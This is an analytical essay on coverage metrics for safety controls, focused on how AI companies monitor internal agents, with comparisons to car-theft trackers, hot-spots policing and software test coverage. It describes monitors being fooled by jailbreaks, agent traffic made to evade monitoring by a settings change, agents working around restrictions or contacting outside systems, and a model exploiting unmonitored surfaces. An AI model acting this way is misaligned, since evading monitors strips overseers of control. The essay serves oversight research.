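# Coverage metrics for AI safety controls and the incentives they create inside firms

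## What is a coverage metric, and why do firms use one?

A coverage metric is the percentage of something that goes through a safety check. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that it monitors 99.9% of its internal coding traffic (the software work that AI systems do inside the company) for signs that those systems are acting against their developers' intentions. Such metrics are much older than AI agents. Software teams have long reported the share of their code that their tests run, and IT departments have long reported the share of their machines that have the latest security fix.

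Read plainly, the 99.9% figure means that a monitoring system received all but about one part in a thousand of the coding traffic that OpenAI counted. This matters because no monitor can catch misbehaviour in traffic that never reaches it. The figure does not show that OpenAI would notice 99.9% of bad behaviour, or that 99.9% of the danger has gone, though readers could easily draw either conclusion.

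### Numerator, denominator, surface

A *control* is any check meant to prevent, detect or limit harm, such as a test, a patch, an approval step or a program that reads logs. A coverage metric divides the number of items that passed through the control (the numerator) by the number of items somebody counted as in scope (the denominator). In OpenAI's case, the control is a monitor, the items are pieces of coding traffic, and the scope is the coding that AI systems do inside the company.

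Much of the difficulty in measuring coverage is determining the denominator. A firm can count an item only if it knows the item exists and decides that it belongs in the total. An IT department that has patched all 900 computers in its inventory reports 100% coverage even if employees connect another 100 personal laptops every morning, because those laptops aren't in the inventory.

With AI, the unlisted items tend to be on a different *surface*, a distinct setting in which an AI system acts, such as a coding tool, a test environment or a platform where contractors work. A firm can monitor one surface almost completely and another hardly at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at the AI governance institute GovAI, warns that high coverage within one category of activity can leave important gaps elsewhere. At OpenAI,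 for example, staff of two AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks with access to the company's internal code, largely to estimate what fraction of its internal agents' activity it monitored (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*). They estimated 75% to 94% for the company's stronger models (Reuters story in Claims Journal, *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System*, 2026), but 99.2% for traffic through the coding tool Codex alone (Cross, 2026, *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*). Both figures are for traffic "eligible" for monitoring, which is a slightly weaker measure than traffic that a monitor has read.

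Coverage also depends on the unit counted. Suppose that a firm logs 1,000 sessions in a week. In 999 of them the AI takes 20 actions each, and in the last it takes 20,000 actions unattended, with no monitor reading them. Coverage is 99.9% if the firm counts sessions, but about 50% if it counts actions. Covering 99% of actions is also different from covering 99% of sessions. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) calculates that at 99% coverage, a run of 100 independent actions has a 63% chance of including at least one that the monitor misses.

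The same division turns up in fields that otherwise have little in common.

| Control | What counts as covered | Denominator | Harm the figure stands for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tests | Lines of code that ran at least once during testing | Lines of code in the program | Faults that reach users |
| Security patches | Machines with the fix installed | Machines in the inventory | Break-ins through known weaknesses |
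| Safety checklist | Items that staff marked as done | Items on the list | Injuries from a forgotten step |
| Monitoring of AI | Sessions or actions that a monitor received | Sessions or actions on the surfaces in scope | Sabotage, leaks, attacks on outsiders |
| Approval of AI actions | Actions that a person or a program cleared beforehand | Actions that the rules say need clearance | Damage that nobody can undo |

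Nothing in the last column enters the calculation. A line of code counts as covered once a test has run it, even if the test would not detect a wrong answer, and a checklist item counts once somebody has ticked it. In every row, the firm counts something it can see and assumes the harm will change with it. People have used the metrics in the first three rows long enough to have a record of how well this works, but the record for AI is short.

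### Agents and monitors

An *AI agent* is an AI model that works towards a goal someone gives it by taking a series of steps on a computer, such as editing files, running programs or searching the web. It looks at the result of each step before choosing the next. An *internal agent* is one that a developer uses in its own research, engineering or testing. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study for the safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a figure from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. People cannot follow the work of that many agents as it happens.

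Firms would have reason to want safety controls on the AI agents they use internally. Charnock and colleagues note that these agents may run with fewer guardrails than the products a company sells, and that some can reach the code the company runs on, the tests it uses to judge whether a model is safe, or the weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. An agent with such access could do damage that a customer's chatbot could not.

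So companies have machines do most of the reading. A *monitor* is a model or a rule that checks an agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning, and flags whatever looks suspicious. People then review some of what it flags and decide what to do. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, *offline monitoring*, in which all this happens after the agent has acted. If an agent deletes a database at noon, an offline monitor may flag the deletion at 12:15, too late to prevent it.

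The alternative is to check an action before it runs and refuse it if it looks dangerous. Companies do some of this. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a laboratory that monitors nearly all its internal coding traffic and runs an offline channel, but reserves blocking for the most autonomous uses of its agents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, blocking monitors generally stop single actions, so an agent can keep looking for a workaround at machine speed, and firms that blocked more aggressively would probably work more slowly.

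A coverage metric can be misleading because its numerator can include both actions that a monitor could have stopped and actions that a monitor only read afterward. Each counts as one covered action unless the firm reports the two kinds separately.

### Passing through, working, and acting on the result

A coverage figure like 99.9% measures only the share of items that passed through a control. People tend to assume it also shows that the control worked and that someone acted on what it found. Charnock and colleagues separate these three things in their proposals for outside inspection of AI companies, under the headings of monitor coverage, monitor accuracy, and escalation and review.

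How well a monitor works depends on its *catch rate*, the share of harmful items passing through it that it flags. The catch rate can be low even when coverage is complete. When METR tested some of Anthropic's monitors in March 2026, it found that basic jailbreaks, text that gets a model to ignore its instructions, reliably fooled them, even when the monitor had a warning about the attack. A session in which this happened would still have counted as covered. The catch rate also depends on what the monitor can see. In another METR study that Charnock and colleagues cite, average catch rates rose from 52% to 80% when monitors could also read the agent's reasoning, an improvement that would not change a coverage figure.

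Running the most capable monitor on all traffic is very costly, so developers often use cheap monitors for most of it and save the strong ones for activity they judge risky. This seems a sensible way to spend a limited budget. However, it means a firm can reach a high coverage figure with weak monitors, and readers can't tell this from the percentage alone.

A flag is useful only if someone acts on it. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) each week, and that people read about 50 of them after automatic filters and AI-written summaries have narrowed the set. This small share is not necessarily a problem, because a cautious monitor will raise many false alarms, but it would be one if the filters discarded serious cases along with trivial ones. Anthropic has said that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising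 and human review steps. GovAI objects to the company's published catch rates for much the same reason, since they measure how often a monitor flags a planted attack but not how often the attack gets through the later filters to a person.

Even when a flag reaches someone, the response takes time. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, an agent had found a way to contact a chatbot outside the company. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Coverage and detection had both worked, but OpenAI didn't stop the run until two and a half hours after the review began.

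### Why firms count coverage anyway

Given all this, it may look odd that firms report coverage first and the rest later or never. Their reasons are mostly good ones.

A coverage metric is easy to calculate because it needs only two counts, and the firm usually has both in logs that it keeps for other purposes. A catch rate takes more work, because someone has to write convincing examples of harmful behaviour, plant them and check whether they are caught. GovAI points out that the result is informative only if the planted attacks resemble real ones. Finding out what agents did in a real incident can take far more work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research went through about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries. Charnock and colleagues estimate that the AI-assisted part of the analysis cost roughly $400,000.

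A percentage also lets a manager compare different teams. One team may run 40 machines and another 40,000, but "95% patched" is easy to understand for either. Such comparisons work tolerably well inside a firm as long as someone central defines the denominator, but they currently work much less well between firms. Pistillo and colleagues complain that AI companies disclose such information voluntarily, sporadically and each by its own measures. Anthropic's coverage claim, for instance, applies only to its most-used internal platform.

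A firm can also compute coverage on the day it switches a control on, before anything has gone wrong, and can see the figure change as it does more work. Serious accidents are so rare that counting them reveals very little for years. Suppose that a firm can expect one grave incident every four years, and that a new control halves this to one every eight. If incidents arrive at random, the chance of two years without one is about 61% without the control and 78% with it, so two clean years would be very weak evidence that the control had helped. OpenAI was in something like this position in March 2026, when it said that its monitoring had found agents working around restrictions but no real case of sabotage. A firm that finds no sabotage may have well-behaved agents or a monitor that misses things.

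Auditors also like coverage metrics because they can repeat the count. An outsider can ask which traffic the firm exempts, read the rules that send some traffic to weaker monitors, and run test traffic through the system to see whether a monitor picks it up. The numerator is easier to check this way than the denominator. During its visit to Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting on a computer made agent traffic register as something else, so that a monitor was much less likely to read it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and an auditor who had only the logs would probably have missed it.

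People outside the company also want a number. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing regular figures, including measures of how well the company oversees its agents. It argues that the public, third parties and governments need better visibility into what happens there. GovAI's list of what companies should publish begins with the share of model outputs they monitor, broken down by type of deployment. It also includes how many planted attacks reach human review, how many of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. A company that wants to show that it is cooperating will find the share of outputs monitored by far the easiest of these to supply.

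These reasons explain why the figure exists and is likely to spread, but they all concern how convenient it is to count. They don't establish whether a higher figure means less risk, which is presumably what a firm hopes for when it raises its coverage from 90% to 99%.

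## How far can a coverage figure differ from the risk removed?

When a firm raises its coverage from 90% to 99%, the control covers nine percentage points more of its activity, but the added share of its risk may be far larger or smaller, because actions differ in how much harm they can do. Monitoring the few agents that can change the firm's security settings barely raises coverage, but it may matter much more than monitoring a million more routine edits, which raises coverage a lot.

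### Weighting each action by its harm

Suppose a firm's agents work on several surfaces, numbered i = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Surface i has nᵢ actions, and a share cᵢ of them passes through the monitor. Each action on surface i has an expected harm rᵢ, which is the chance that it goes wrong multiplied by the damage it would do if nothing stopped it.

*Count coverage*, the ordinary kind, gives every action the same weight:

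C = Σ nᵢcᵢ / Σ nᵢ

The sign Σ means "add up over all surfaces". *Risk-weighted coverage* gives each action as much weight as the harm expected from it:

R = Σ nᵢrᵢcᵢ / Σ nᵢrᵢ

To see how the two are related, divide the top and bottom of R by the total number of actions. The top becomes the average of r × c over all actions, and the bottom becomes the average of r. The covariance of c and r is, by definition, the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Since the average of c over all actions is just C, the top equals C × mean(r) + Cov(c, r). Dividing by mean(r) gives

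R = C + Cov(c, r) / mean(r)

Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. If a firm chooses which actions to monitor at random, coverage has nothing to do with danger, the covariance is about zero, and the two figures agree. If the firm covers its most dangerous actions first, the covariance is positive and count coverage understates the protection. If the covered actions are the safer ones, the covariance is negative and count coverage overstates it. (The averages have to run over actions. An average over surfaces would give a tiny surface as much weight as a huge one.)

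At an AI company, the covariance could be positive or negative. Firms aim some of their strongest controls at the agents they consider riskiest, which pushes the covariance up. But standard traffic through one popular tool is the easiest to cover, while an agent with unusual permissions may well run in a setting built for a single project, which would push it down. An outsider who knows only C can't tell which tendency is stronger.

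### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a firm runs a million agent sessions and monitors 999,000 of them. Each monitored session has an expected harm of 1 unit, and each of the 1,000 unmonitored sessions has an expected harm of 1,000 units.

Monitoring covers 999,000 of 1,000,000 sessions, so count coverage is 99.9%. The monitored sessions carry 999,000 units of harm and the unmonitored ones carry 1,000,000, so risk-weighted coverage is 999,000 out of 1,999,000, or about 50%. The identity gives the same answer. The covariance is about −0.998 and mean harm per session is 1.999. Dividing the first by the second gives a correction of about −0.499, and 0.999 − 0.499 = 0.50.

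Suppose the firm instead monitored only the 1,000 dangerous sessions. Count coverage would fall to 0.1%, but risk-weighted coverage would stay at about 50%.

If an uncovered session is k times as harmful as a covered one, then R = C / (C + (1 − C)k).

| Harm of an uncovered session, compared with a covered one | R when C is 90% | R when C is 99% | R when C is 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
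| 10 times | 47% | 91% | 99% |
| 100 times | 8% | 50% | 91% |
| 1,000 times | 1% | 9% | 50% |

A coverage figure is less likely to mislead when it is very high. At 99.9% coverage, the uncovered sessions have to be about a thousand times as dangerous as the covered ones for half the risk to remain, while at 90% they only have to be nine times as dangerous. So the last few points of coverage are worth having even when a firm is unsure which sessions carry the most risk.

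A ratio of 1,000 is still conceivable. If every action is equally risky, a session of 20,000 actions carries 1,000 times the risk of an ordinary session of 20. Differences in what agents have permission to do could increase the ratio further. The values of r are judgements, and two careful people might disagree about them by a factor of ten, which is the difference between one row of this table and the next.

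### From coverage to interception

Covering an action only gives the firm a chance to stop it. The *interception rate* is the share of all expected harm that is covered, flagged and acted on in time. In the simplest case, it is the product of risk-weighted coverage, the catch rate and the share of flags that somebody acts on before the damage is done.

Suppose the firm in the example has a monitor with a catch rate of 80%, and its staff act in time on 75% of the flags. The interception rate is then 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.75, so the firm can truthfully report 99.9% coverage while stopping about 30% of the harm.

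Changing one input at a time shows where the firm should spend its effort.

| Change | Count coverage | Interception rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 30% |
| The monitor flags every harmful session it reads | 99.9% | 37.5% |
| Staff act in time on every flag | 99.9% | 40% |
| The monitor also reads half of the 1,000 missing sessions | 99.95% | 45% |
| The monitor also reads all of the missing sessions | 100% | 60% |

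Covering the remaining thousand sessions doubles the interception rate but raises the published coverage figure by only 0.1 percentage points. A perfect monitor would add 7.5 points to the interception rate and would probably be much harder to build.

This ranking comes from the invented numbers, but it follows a general rule. When three factors are multiplied, adding one percentage point to any of them raises the result by the product of the other two, in percentage points. Here a point of risk-weighted coverage adds 0.6 points of interception, a point of timely action adds 0.4, and a point of catch rate adds 0.375. A point added to the smallest factor always raises interception the most. A firm with 95% risk-weighted coverage and a 40% catch rate should therefore work on its monitor instead of its coverage. A point on one factor may cost far more than a point on another, so a firm can use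 the rule to decide where to look first, but not how to spend its budget.

Simple multiplication also assumes that the monitor is equally good everywhere. Suppose the firm covers all million sessions, but the monitor catches 80% of the harm in ordinary sessions and only 20% in the dangerous ones, perhaps because they are long and unfamiliar. Its catch rate averages 79.9% across sessions, but it flags only about 50% of the harm. If the firm acts in time on 75% of flags, the interception rate is 37.5%, well below the 60% in the last row of the table. Like a coverage figure, an average catch rate can mislead because it counts every session equally, even when much of the harm is in a few of them.

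### When the threat can move

The analysis so far treats r as fixed, so covering a surface removes harm there without affecting harm elsewhere. This is reasonable for accidents, because an agent that deletes the wrong database after misreading an instruction did not choose to act when it was unmonitored.

Someone who means to do harm may deliberately use the sessions a firm doesn't monitor. Suppose half of the harm on monitored sessions comes from a source that can see which sessions the firm monitors and moves to the unmonitored ones. Risk-weighted coverage then drops from 50% to 25%, and the interception rate from 30% to 15%, but count coverage stays at about 99.9% if only a few sessions are involved. In the extreme case where every threat can see the gaps and move freely, only the coverage of the weakest surface matters, and the firm intercepts nothing if that coverage is zero.

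Criminologists use the term *displacement* when a control pushes offenders towards targets it doesn't cover. A control can also deter offenders from those targets, which is called *diffusion of benefits*. Car theft is a good case for comparing the two because the same device has been sold in both hidden and visible forms.

*Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft* (Gonzalez-Navarro, 2008) models a thief who weighs the payment for delivering a stolen car against the effort of stealing it and the chance of going to jail. If trackers are visible, the thief can see which cars carry a higher chance of failure and steals the others. If trackers are hidden, every car of the same type carries the same average risk to the thief, so thefts fall for protected and unprotected cars alike.

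### The hidden tracker

LoJack is a small radio transmitter that an installer hides in one of many possible places in a car. When the owner reports a theft, the police switch it on remotely and follow the signal. Nothing on the outside of the car reveals it, so a thief is no less likely to pick a car that has one. If theft falls when LoJack comes to a city, the cause has to be something broader, such as thieves' fear that any car they steal might have one.

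Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, used this feature to measure how much a hidden control protects people who don't have it. LoJack reached Massachusetts in 1986, south Florida in 1988 and 12 markets by the end of 1994, so Ayres and Levitt could compare cities that had it with cities that didn't yet. According to a set of course slides on the study, *Lojack*, the data covered 57 American cities with more than 250,000 people from 1981 to 1994, and included local economies, policing and the ages of residents. Because installers put LoJack almost entirely in new cars, only about 2% of all cars in a market had it after five years.

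Thefts nevertheless fell sharply after LoJack arrived. *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports falls of 50% in Boston, 35% in Newark and almost 20% in Los Angeles and Long Beach. In central cities, every three devices eliminated about one theft a year, and nearly all of the prevented thefts were of other people's cars. The course slides put car theft in the LoJack cities at about 18 a year for every 1,000 residents. At that rate, and assuming one car for every two residents, three ordinary cars would together suffer only about one theft every nine years.

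Coverage of 2% could do so much partly because anyone who handles enough stolen cars will eventually get one with a tracker. The slides give the example of a "chop shop", a garage that strips stolen cars for parts. If 3% of cars have LoJack and the garage takes in 50 stolen cars a year, there is a 78% chance that at least one has a tracker. With 100 cars, the chance is 95%.

Criminals who steal repeatedly risk losing more than one car when they take one with a tracker, because it leads the police to their garage. NBER reports that arrests were three times as common for stolen cars with LoJack as for those without, and that LoJack enabled police in Los Angeles to break up 53 chop shops. Tracing one stolen car could therefore prevent many later thefts.

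Ayres and Levitt estimate that in high-crime areas, one more LoJack car tracker benefited society by up to 15 times what it cost society. Buyers and their insurers got less than a tenth of that benefit, and as a result far too few people bought one.

These effects may be overstated, because car theft was changing quickly across America at the time. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a report for the British Home Office, looked at ten states that had LoJack and found that theft peaked before the device arrived in four of them. Thefts in New York fell sharply for three years before LoJack arrived, and thefts in Miami kept rising for several years afterwards. Boston is the strongest evidence for the device, since car theft there fell from 1986 while violence in the city kept rising until 1991. Morgan and colleagues reasonably conclude that LoJack may have contributed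 to the turnaround in some areas, particularly Boston, but was not the only cause. The Boston result makes it plausible that a hidden control can reduce harm by a percentage many times its coverage, but it would be rash to expect a 50% fall from 2% coverage elsewhere.

### The same tracker, made visible

Starting in 2001, Ford put LoJack into selected new models at no charge in only four Mexican states, and its dealers advertised which models had it. The device was still hidden, but a thief could now tell that a car had it by recognising the model, such as the Ford Windstar.

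Gonzalez-Navarro (2013), in *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, used insurers' reports of individual thefts from 1999 to 2004 to compare theft risk before and after the programme began. Thefts of the equipped cars fell by 48%, from about 247 a year to 128. Thefts of the same models in states without LoJack rose by about 22 a year, which offset 18% of that reduction. In the nearest of those states, the risk for these models rose by 156%. Other models showed no clear change, probably because the thieves' buyers wanted parts for particular cars.

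So visible coverage still prevented about 97 thefts a year on balance, but it shifted others to people who had no protection. The displaced share is rather uncertain. The 2008 version of the study concluded that thieves had replaced most of the prevented thefts with thefts in neighbouring states, while the version published five years later put the share at about a fifth.

In Mexico, Ford paid for only the first year of tracking. Only 60% of owners renewed, and thieves couldn't tell which cars were still covered. Theft risk was 51% lower than expected in the first year, when every equipped car had the service, and 44% lower in the second. Losing two-fifths of the coverage reduced the benefit only slightly, though Gonzalez-Navarro notes that thieves may simply not have known that the service could lapse.

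### Old cars without locks

Partial coverage looks less encouraging when thieves can see the device or infer its presence from the car's age. Webb's *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* compares countries that introduced the same kind of lock at different speeds.

West Germany made anti-theft devices compulsory on cars and motorcycles over about a year in 1961–62, and thefts of motor vehicles were 20% lower in 1963 than in 1960. Britain began fitting locks around 1970, but only to new cars. By 1973, 37% of cars in London had one, and thefts nationally were 42% higher than in 1969. The locks did work on the cars that had them, since new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen vehicles to 5.1% in the sample studied. But the risk to older cars nearly doubled. The general rise in theft might account for some of that increase, but the shift from new cars to old ones is hard to explain unless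 thieves switched to cars without locks.

Even Germany's rule left out slow mopeds, and thefts of mopeds and motorcycles grew until they made up 70% of all vehicle thefts in 1980. Webb suggests that thieves may have switched from cars to these vehicles, although motorcycle locks were also easier to break.

Morgan and colleagues found a similar pattern with electronic immobilisers, which prevent an engine from starting without its key. In the seven countries they studied, it took between eight and 14 years for half of all vehicles to have one. In Australia, thefts kept rising until 2001 because thieves still had plenty of older cars to choose from. In all seven countries, thefts fell by between 34% and 46% in the five years after about half of vehicles had immobilisers. Thefts in England and Wales had already fallen by 33% in the five years before that point, so half is not a fixed threshold.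 But the evidence suggests that a visible control can reduce the total only slightly while there are still plenty of easy targets nearby, and then reduce it substantially as they run out.

Displacement did not erase the benefit in the long run. *The engine immobilizer*, a study of the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008, estimates that making the device compulsory on new cars halved the risk of theft on average, even after counting thefts that moved to unprotected cars. But some of the thieves who carried on turned to worse methods. Morgan and colleagues mention burglaries to get car keys, and robberies. In the terms used above, the number of attacks fell, while the harm per attack, r, rose for some of those that remained.

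### Police on some streets and not others

With the British locks, harm moved to where the control was absent, but research on policing mostly points to the opposite effect. "Hot spots" policing concentrates officers on the few streets or addresses where much of a city's crime takes place. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies containing 78 tests of this approach. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of the tests, although the average effect was small. Evaluators also checked the surrounding area in 46 tests, and overall, crime was more likely to have fallen there than to have moved in.

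Reviews of other preventive measures have found the same. Morgan and colleagues describe a Dutch review of 55 studies in which 33 found some displacement, but none found enough to cancel the benefit. They also caution that most studies measured only the same crime a short distance away, and so would have missed a burglar who switched to shoplifting or waited a month.

The largest experiment is less reassuring. In 2016, Bogotá worked with Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both, or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets, but crime, especially property crime, seems to have moved to nearby streets. The results rule out a citywide reduction in crime of more than 2%. Smaller studies may have missed a similar shift, since a slight increase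 spread over many neighbouring streets is hard to tell from chance.

In an earlier version of the Bogotá paper, Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move more readily than crimes of passion. This difference may explain much of the disagreement. A person who steals for a living will walk two streets further, but a fight that a police officer prevents outside a bar may not break out somewhere else. The Mexican thieves fit this account, since they followed particular models across state lines to supply a market for parts.

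### When partial coverage is worth more than its percentage

Suppose a firm can afford to run a strong monitor on only 3% of its agents' sessions. This could remove more or less than 3% of the risk, depending on what the firm is worried about.

Suppose a model has a persistent harmful tendency that shows up in 50 sessions. If the firm monitors about 3% of sessions, chosen at random so that the model cannot tell which ones, and the monitor catches 80% of the harmful behavior it sees, there is a 70% chance of at least one catch. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a single catch gives the firm a reason to examine or withdraw all of them. If staff only close the flagged session, they have dealt with the harm in that session but not with the tendency in the other copies.

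If an agent could do irreparable damage in a single session, the chance of catching it is 3% × 80%, or 2.4%, and an offline monitor may still catch it too late. Coverage is 3% in both cases, but it removes much more than 3% of the risk in the first and slightly less than 3% in the second.

The calculation for 50 sessions assumes that each one gives the monitor an independent chance to catch the model. If the model has found a trick that reliably fools the monitor, reading more sessions won't help. The calculation also assumes that the model can't tell which sessions are unmonitored. A firm that monitors every session in one tool and none in another has created something like Ford's programme in Mexico, where anyone could learn which cars to avoid. An agent pursuing a goal that the monitor would block might exploit this gap if it could work out where the monitor runs, though an agent that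 makes honest mistakes will not.

A firm that publishes its coverage for each surface helps outsiders judge it, but also reveals where it watches least. LoJack's makers put no stickers on the cars, partly because a warning would have prompted thieves to look for the device. If a firm selected sessions at random on every surface, it could publish the rate without revealing which sessions the monitor will read.

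## Does higher code coverage mean fewer bugs?

Software testing has much better data than AI monitoring on whether more coverage means less harm. Researchers can plant bugs in a program and count how many its tests catch, or look up which bugs people later found and fixed. Their results seem to contradict each other largely because the studies compare different things.

### Full coverage with a bug inside

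A test runs part of a program and, if the programmer wrote it well, compares the result with the right answer. Code coverage measures how much of the program the tests run. Imagine a shop that ships orders free to members and to anyone who spends $50 or more, and charges everyone else $5. A programmer writes this:

```
def shipping(total, member):
    fee = 5
    if member or total > 50:
        fee = 0
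    return fee
```

The programmer typed "more than 50" (`>`) instead of "50 or more" (`>=`), so the code wrongly charges $5 to a non-member who spends exactly $50.

*Line coverage*, which is nearly the same as statement coverage, is the share of lines that ran at least once. An $80 order from a member runs all four lines inside the function, so a single test gives 100%. *Branch coverage*, or decision coverage, counts both outcomes of each decision, so the tests also need an order where the customer has to pay. *Modified condition/decision coverage*, or MC/DC, is stricter because the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. This function needs three orders: $20 from a member, $80 from a non-member and $20 from a non-member. The two $20 orders show that membership matters, and the two non-member orders show that the total matters.

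| Orders tested | Tests check the fee? | Line coverage | Branch coverage | MC/DC met? | Bug found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 member | No | 100% | 50% | No | No |
| $80 member, $50 non-member | No | 100% | 100% | No | No |
| $20 member, $80 non-member, $20 non-member | Yes | 100% | 100% | Yes | No |
| $50 non-member | Yes | 75% | 50% | No | Yes |

The only test that finds the bug has the lowest coverage. In the second row, the function returns the wrong fee for the $50 order, but the test still passes because it checks only whether the program crashes. In the third row, the tests check every answer, but they miss the bug because none of the orders is for exactly $50.

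Real bugs can behave the same way. Heartbleed was a 2014 security flaw that let attackers read passwords and secret keys from the memory of web servers. Groce, Alipour and Gopinath (2014), in *Coverage and Its Discontents*, point out that tests could run all of the faulty code repeatedly without exposing the bug. It appeared only when a message misstated its own length.

In Apple's "goto fail" bug, by contrast, a duplicated line made the program skip a security check, so no test could run the lines that did the checking. A coverage report would have marked those lines as never run, but Groce and colleagues suspect that developers might have dismissed the gap as too much trouble to test.

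### Planting faults to see what the tests catch

*Mutation testing* measures whether tests would detect a mistake. A tool creates many *mutants*, which are copies of a program with one small change each, and runs the tests on every mutant. The tests catch a mutant if at least one test fails on it, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants they catch.

In the shipping function, a tool might change `or` to `and`, the fee for free shipping from 0 to 1, or 50 to 60. The three tests that meet MC/DC catch the first two changes but miss the third, because none of their orders falls between $50 and $60. Their mutation score is therefore 67%. The tests that never check the fee also have 100% line coverage, but their mutation score is 0%. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) found gaps nearly this large in practice, with some sets of tests having 100% coverage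 and a mutation score of 4%.

A programmer who sees the missed mutant also has a reason to test an order close to $50, and will probably find the real bug.

Mutation testing is slow because the tool has to run the tests again for each mutant. Some mutants also behave exactly like the original program, so no test could catch them. A mutant is also only a stand-in for a real bug, much as a planted attack on an AI monitor is only a stand-in for a real attack.

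### What 31,000 test suites showed

*Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) is the best-known evidence against coverage. It studied five Java programs of 80,000 to 724,000 lines, including a database and a charting library, each with hundreds or thousands of tests written by its developers. From each program's tests, Inozemtseva and Holmes drew 1,000 random sets ("suites") of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, and so on through 30 and 100, up to 3,000 tests where a program had enough. They measured the coverage of each of the 31,000 suites and the number of mutants it caught.

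Each test suite received two scores. The raw score is the share of all mutants that the suite caught. The normalised score counts only mutants in lines that the suite ran, so it works like a monitor's catch rate. The raw score is roughly coverage multiplied by the normalised score. If one suite covers 50% of a program and catches 80% of the mutants there, its raw score is about 40%. A suite that covers 60% but catches only 70% scores about 42%, although it is less thorough on the code it runs.

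Inozemtseva and Holmes compared coverage with these scores using Kendall's τ (tau). Across all possible pairs of suites, τ is the share in which the suite with more coverage also scored higher, minus the share in which it scored lower. A τ of 1 means the two rankings always agree, 0.8 means they agree in 90% of pairs, and 0 means coverage doesn't help predict the score.

Without controlling for suite size, τ between coverage and the raw score ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. For the normalised score, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.84 in four of the programs. It was −0.35 in the database, because the suites with more coverage ran a lot of code but caught few of the mutants in it.

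The correlations were weaker among suites with the same number of tests, falling to moderate for the raw score and low for the normalised one. In Joda Time, a library for handling dates, τ dropped from at least 0.80 to about zero. In Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, τ for the raw score fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, which is still useful. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than simple ones.

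Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that much of the apparent link between coverage and fault detection arises because bigger test suites tend to cover more code and catch more faults. They still recommend coverage for finding under-tested code, but not as a target for quality. Their data has two weak points. They assumed that any mutant missed by a program's full set of tests was impossible to catch, which removed up to 35% of the mutants. Few of their suites had very high coverage, and some earlier studies had found that coverage mattered mainly at those levels.

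### Comparing projects instead of suites

Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. They collected 1,254 Java projects from GitHub, of which 729 had tests. After dropping projects that wouldn't build or run, they were left with about 230 in which they could compare statement coverage with mutation score. Each project contributed one test suite, the one its developers used.

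Across these projects τ was 0.82, and project size added nothing once coverage was known. Gopinath and colleagues also report that coverage explained 94% of the variation in mutation scores. That figure is probably too high, because they forced their fitted line through zero, which tends to raise it. This doesn't affect τ. For automatically generated tests, τ was 0.54.

Part of the link between coverage and mutation score comes from how the score is measured. No test can catch a mutant in a line that it never runs, and the tools spread mutants across nearly the whole program, so a project with 20% coverage can hardly score much above 20%. Groce and colleagues warn that real bugs may not be spread so evenly, so coverage could predict them less well than it predicts mutants.

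Gopinath and Holmes, who come from opposite sides of the debate, both helped write the third study. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria*, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) argue that holding the size of a suite fixed is the wrong way to judge coverage. Developers don't aim to write exactly 100 tests, nor do they build suites by drawing 100 existing tests at random. Coverage and size also rise together, so holding size fixed weakens the correlation between coverage and fault detection, even if developers wrote more tests because they were trying to cover more code.

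Chen and colleagues raise another objection, which applies to studies of single real bugs but not to the mutation scores that Inozemtseva and Holmes used. In one case, 23 of a program's 6,068 tests could detect a particular bug, so a random tenth of the tests had a 91% chance of including at least one of the 23. When nearly every suite finds the bug, coverage has little left to predict, and its correlation with bug detection has to be low.

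Their own experiment used 231 real bugs. They went through each program's tests in random order and kept a test only if it covered something new. Suites built this way were more likely to find the bug than random suites of the same size. Choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutants caught until there was nothing left to cover, after which it was best to switch to mutants. However, when they cut suites that could find a bug down to just enough tests to preserve coverage, many lost much of their ability to find it, which the coverage figure would not have shown.

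All three studies can be right because they compare different things. Inozemtseva and Holmes compared random subsets of the same test suite, which differ mostly by chance. Gopinath and colleagues compared projects whose developers had tested with very different amounts of care. Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing the next test.

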